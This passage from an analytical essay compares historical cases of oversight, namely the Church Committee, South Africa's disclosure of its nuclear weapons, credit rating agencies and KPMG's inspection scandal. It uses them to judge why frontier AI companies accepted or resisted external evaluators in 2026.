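In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had illegally spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. President Nixon had resigned four months earlier, and Congress had little trust left in the executive. In January 1975 the Senate created a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies.

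Senior officials disagreed about how to respond. William Colby, who ran the CIA, thought Congress had a right to know and that the agency would survive only by cooperating. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought Colby was giving away far too much. President Ford dismissed Colby in November 1975. Ford also asked the committee to keep secret its report on plots to kill foreign leaders, but the committee published it. His administration objected again when Church revealed that telegraph companies had for decades given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA).

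Church's committee negotiated access to sensitive files. Its staff read them under agreed security rules, and the agencies could argue for removing details such as agents' names. The committee still published damaging findings, including that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. A separate House committee fought the executive branch much harder over who could declassify documents. In January 1976 the House voted to keep that committee's report secret, although someone soon leaked it.

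In December 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. Officials linked his death to the recent exposure of intelligence secrets, although a small magazine, not the Church Committee, had named him. Support for tight limits on the agencies weakened afterwards. The danger to agents was real, but the officials used it against the committee's inquiry, which apparently hadn't caused it.

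The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 then required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the United States. By then the old arrangement no longer protected intelligence officers, who feared lawsuits and prosecution for things their superiors had told them to do. A court order gave them clear permission. The law also protected telephone companies from being sued for obeying such orders.

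The agencies kept most of their secrecy. The permanent committees usually meet in private, and the president can choose to tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. The special court normally hears only the government's side. Congress never passed a broader bill that would have spelled out what each agency could and couldn't do.

Those concessions mattered later. Files that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under a secret ruling of that court, which the intelligence committees had known but the public hadn't. In 2014 the CIA's director apologised because his staff had improperly searched computers that Senate investigators were using at a CIA site. Auditors who accept managed access often have to work on the audited party's equipment, so they need some way to stop that party from watching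 them.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the late 1970s and 1980s. F.W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to take them apart. In July 1991, after they had finished, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived later that year. The government declared its nuclear material to them but didn't mention the bombs. De Klerk admitted to parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had built them. He then let the inspectors visit the former weapons sites and question people who had worked there.

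One explanation is that South Africa accepted inspection because it had nothing left to protect. This fits the timing, because the government admitted the inspectors only after dismantling the bombs. It also destroyed design documents before the announcement and hid the programme's history from the inspectors for more than a year. If it had cared only about regaining the world's trust, it could have declared the bombs in 1990 and let outsiders watch it destroy them.

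However, this doesn't explain why South Africa dismantled the bombs. The country could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons, and de Klerk hoped that joining would help end its isolation. The IAEA had removed South Africa from its governing board in 1977. The bombs had also become less useful, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Some historians add that white leaders didn't want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons.

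Iraq, like South Africa before it, had little left for inspectors to find by the late 1990s, yet it kept obstructing them, as Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, whereas South Africa could expect better treatment after a clean report. South Africa had much less to lose from inspection because it had no bombs, but it probably also needed the prospect of a reward to accept it.

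The inspectors could check South Africa's claims because its enrichment plant had kept operating records. They used the records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had produced and compared the estimate with what remained. If the government had destroyed the records along with the bomb designs, its claims would have been much harder to verify.

### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations for how incumbents treat audits imply different responses to the same change. The table shows the expected responses to four changes, assuming an incumbent has only one motive.

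| Main motive | Immunity that binds every enforcer | Cleared inspectors who report in secret | Auditors assigned at random | A scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of replacement | Still resists | Accepts, if the report stays away from anyone who could remove it | Resists more | Accepts once refusing looks more dangerous |
| Distrust of promises | Accepts | Accepts, if prosecutors can't get the report | No change | Resists more, unless the facts will come out anyway |
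| Real security cost | No change | Accepts | Accepts, if every candidate has a clearance | No change |
| Wish to control the audit | No change | Accepts, if it picks the inspectors | Refuses | Announces an audit it controls |

The events of 2026 are most informative about how scandal affects companies' willingness to accept inspection. The leading companies pledged to host evaluators only after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI then loosened the terms it had imposed in June. Its secrets hadn't become less valuable over the summer, so protecting them can't have been its only reason for the earlier terms. The change is consistent with OpenAI having begun to see refusal as riskier than inspection. But it also kept the power to choose Apollo's staff and the training run that METR could study, as we'd expect if it wanted to control the audit.

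OpenAI's behaviour fits less well with that of a company that mainly distrusts promises. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, even though several enforcers were investigating it. It also became faster at disclosing incidents after the Medicare breach, alerting the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. But it may have expected the victims to find out anyway, which would be consistent with distrust.

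Cleared inspectors have worked quite well with security agencies. American agencies that fought public inquiries in 1975 have lived for decades with committees that mostly hear them in secret. We'd expect this if they had objected to the security risk, but also if officials had feared for their jobs, since a secret finding rarely ends a career. The telegram programme suggests that security wasn't the only concern. The NSA had shut it down months before Church described it in public, so the disclosure endangered no current collection under the programme, yet the administration still tried to prevent it.

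Random assignment of inspectors has met the strongest resistance. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage bonds, and the banks that issued the bonds chose and paid the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign an agency to each such bond. The final law required a study instead, the SEC never created the board, and issuers still choose who rates their bonds.

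The accounting firm KPMG provides further evidence that audited parties value control over selection. Between 2015 and 2017, people hired from the Oversight Board helped some of KPMG's senior staff obtain confidential lists of the firm's audits that the Board planned to inspect. The staff used the lists to tidy up the files for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. The firm had accepted inspection for more than a decade, but these staff evidently still saw inspections they couldn't prepare for as a threat.

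No frontier company has yet had to accept an auditor chosen at random. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts should provide a partial test.

Immunity is the least tested of the four changes, and Australia may provide the first good evidence. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". It also recommends that regulators be barred from penalising companies on the basis of certain mandatory incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could still investigate the same incident independently. If this becomes law and companies report many more near misses, distrust of promises was probably holding them back. Near misses would be better evidence than breaches, because victims may discover a breach on their own. But companies will also have a legal duty to report, so researchers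 would need to compare Australia with a country that imposes the duty without the protection.

We should be careful about drawing general lessons from Enron, the Church Committee and South Africa, because we chose them as cases where oversight followed. Suppose 20 industries had a serious scandal and only four ended up with lasting oversight. Anyone who studied just those four would find a scandal every time and might conclude that scandals lead to lasting oversight, even though in 16 of the 20 industries they didn't.

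Disasters and exposures don't always lead to reform. The rating agencies kept their old way of being paid after the 2008 financial crisis, a much larger disaster than Enron. The exposure of secret American biodefence projects in September 2001 didn't revive the inspection protocol that the United States had rejected that July. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed partly through luck, because WorldCom admitted its accounting fraud while the bill was still before the Senate. If the admission had come a year later, the accountants might have blocked reform again.
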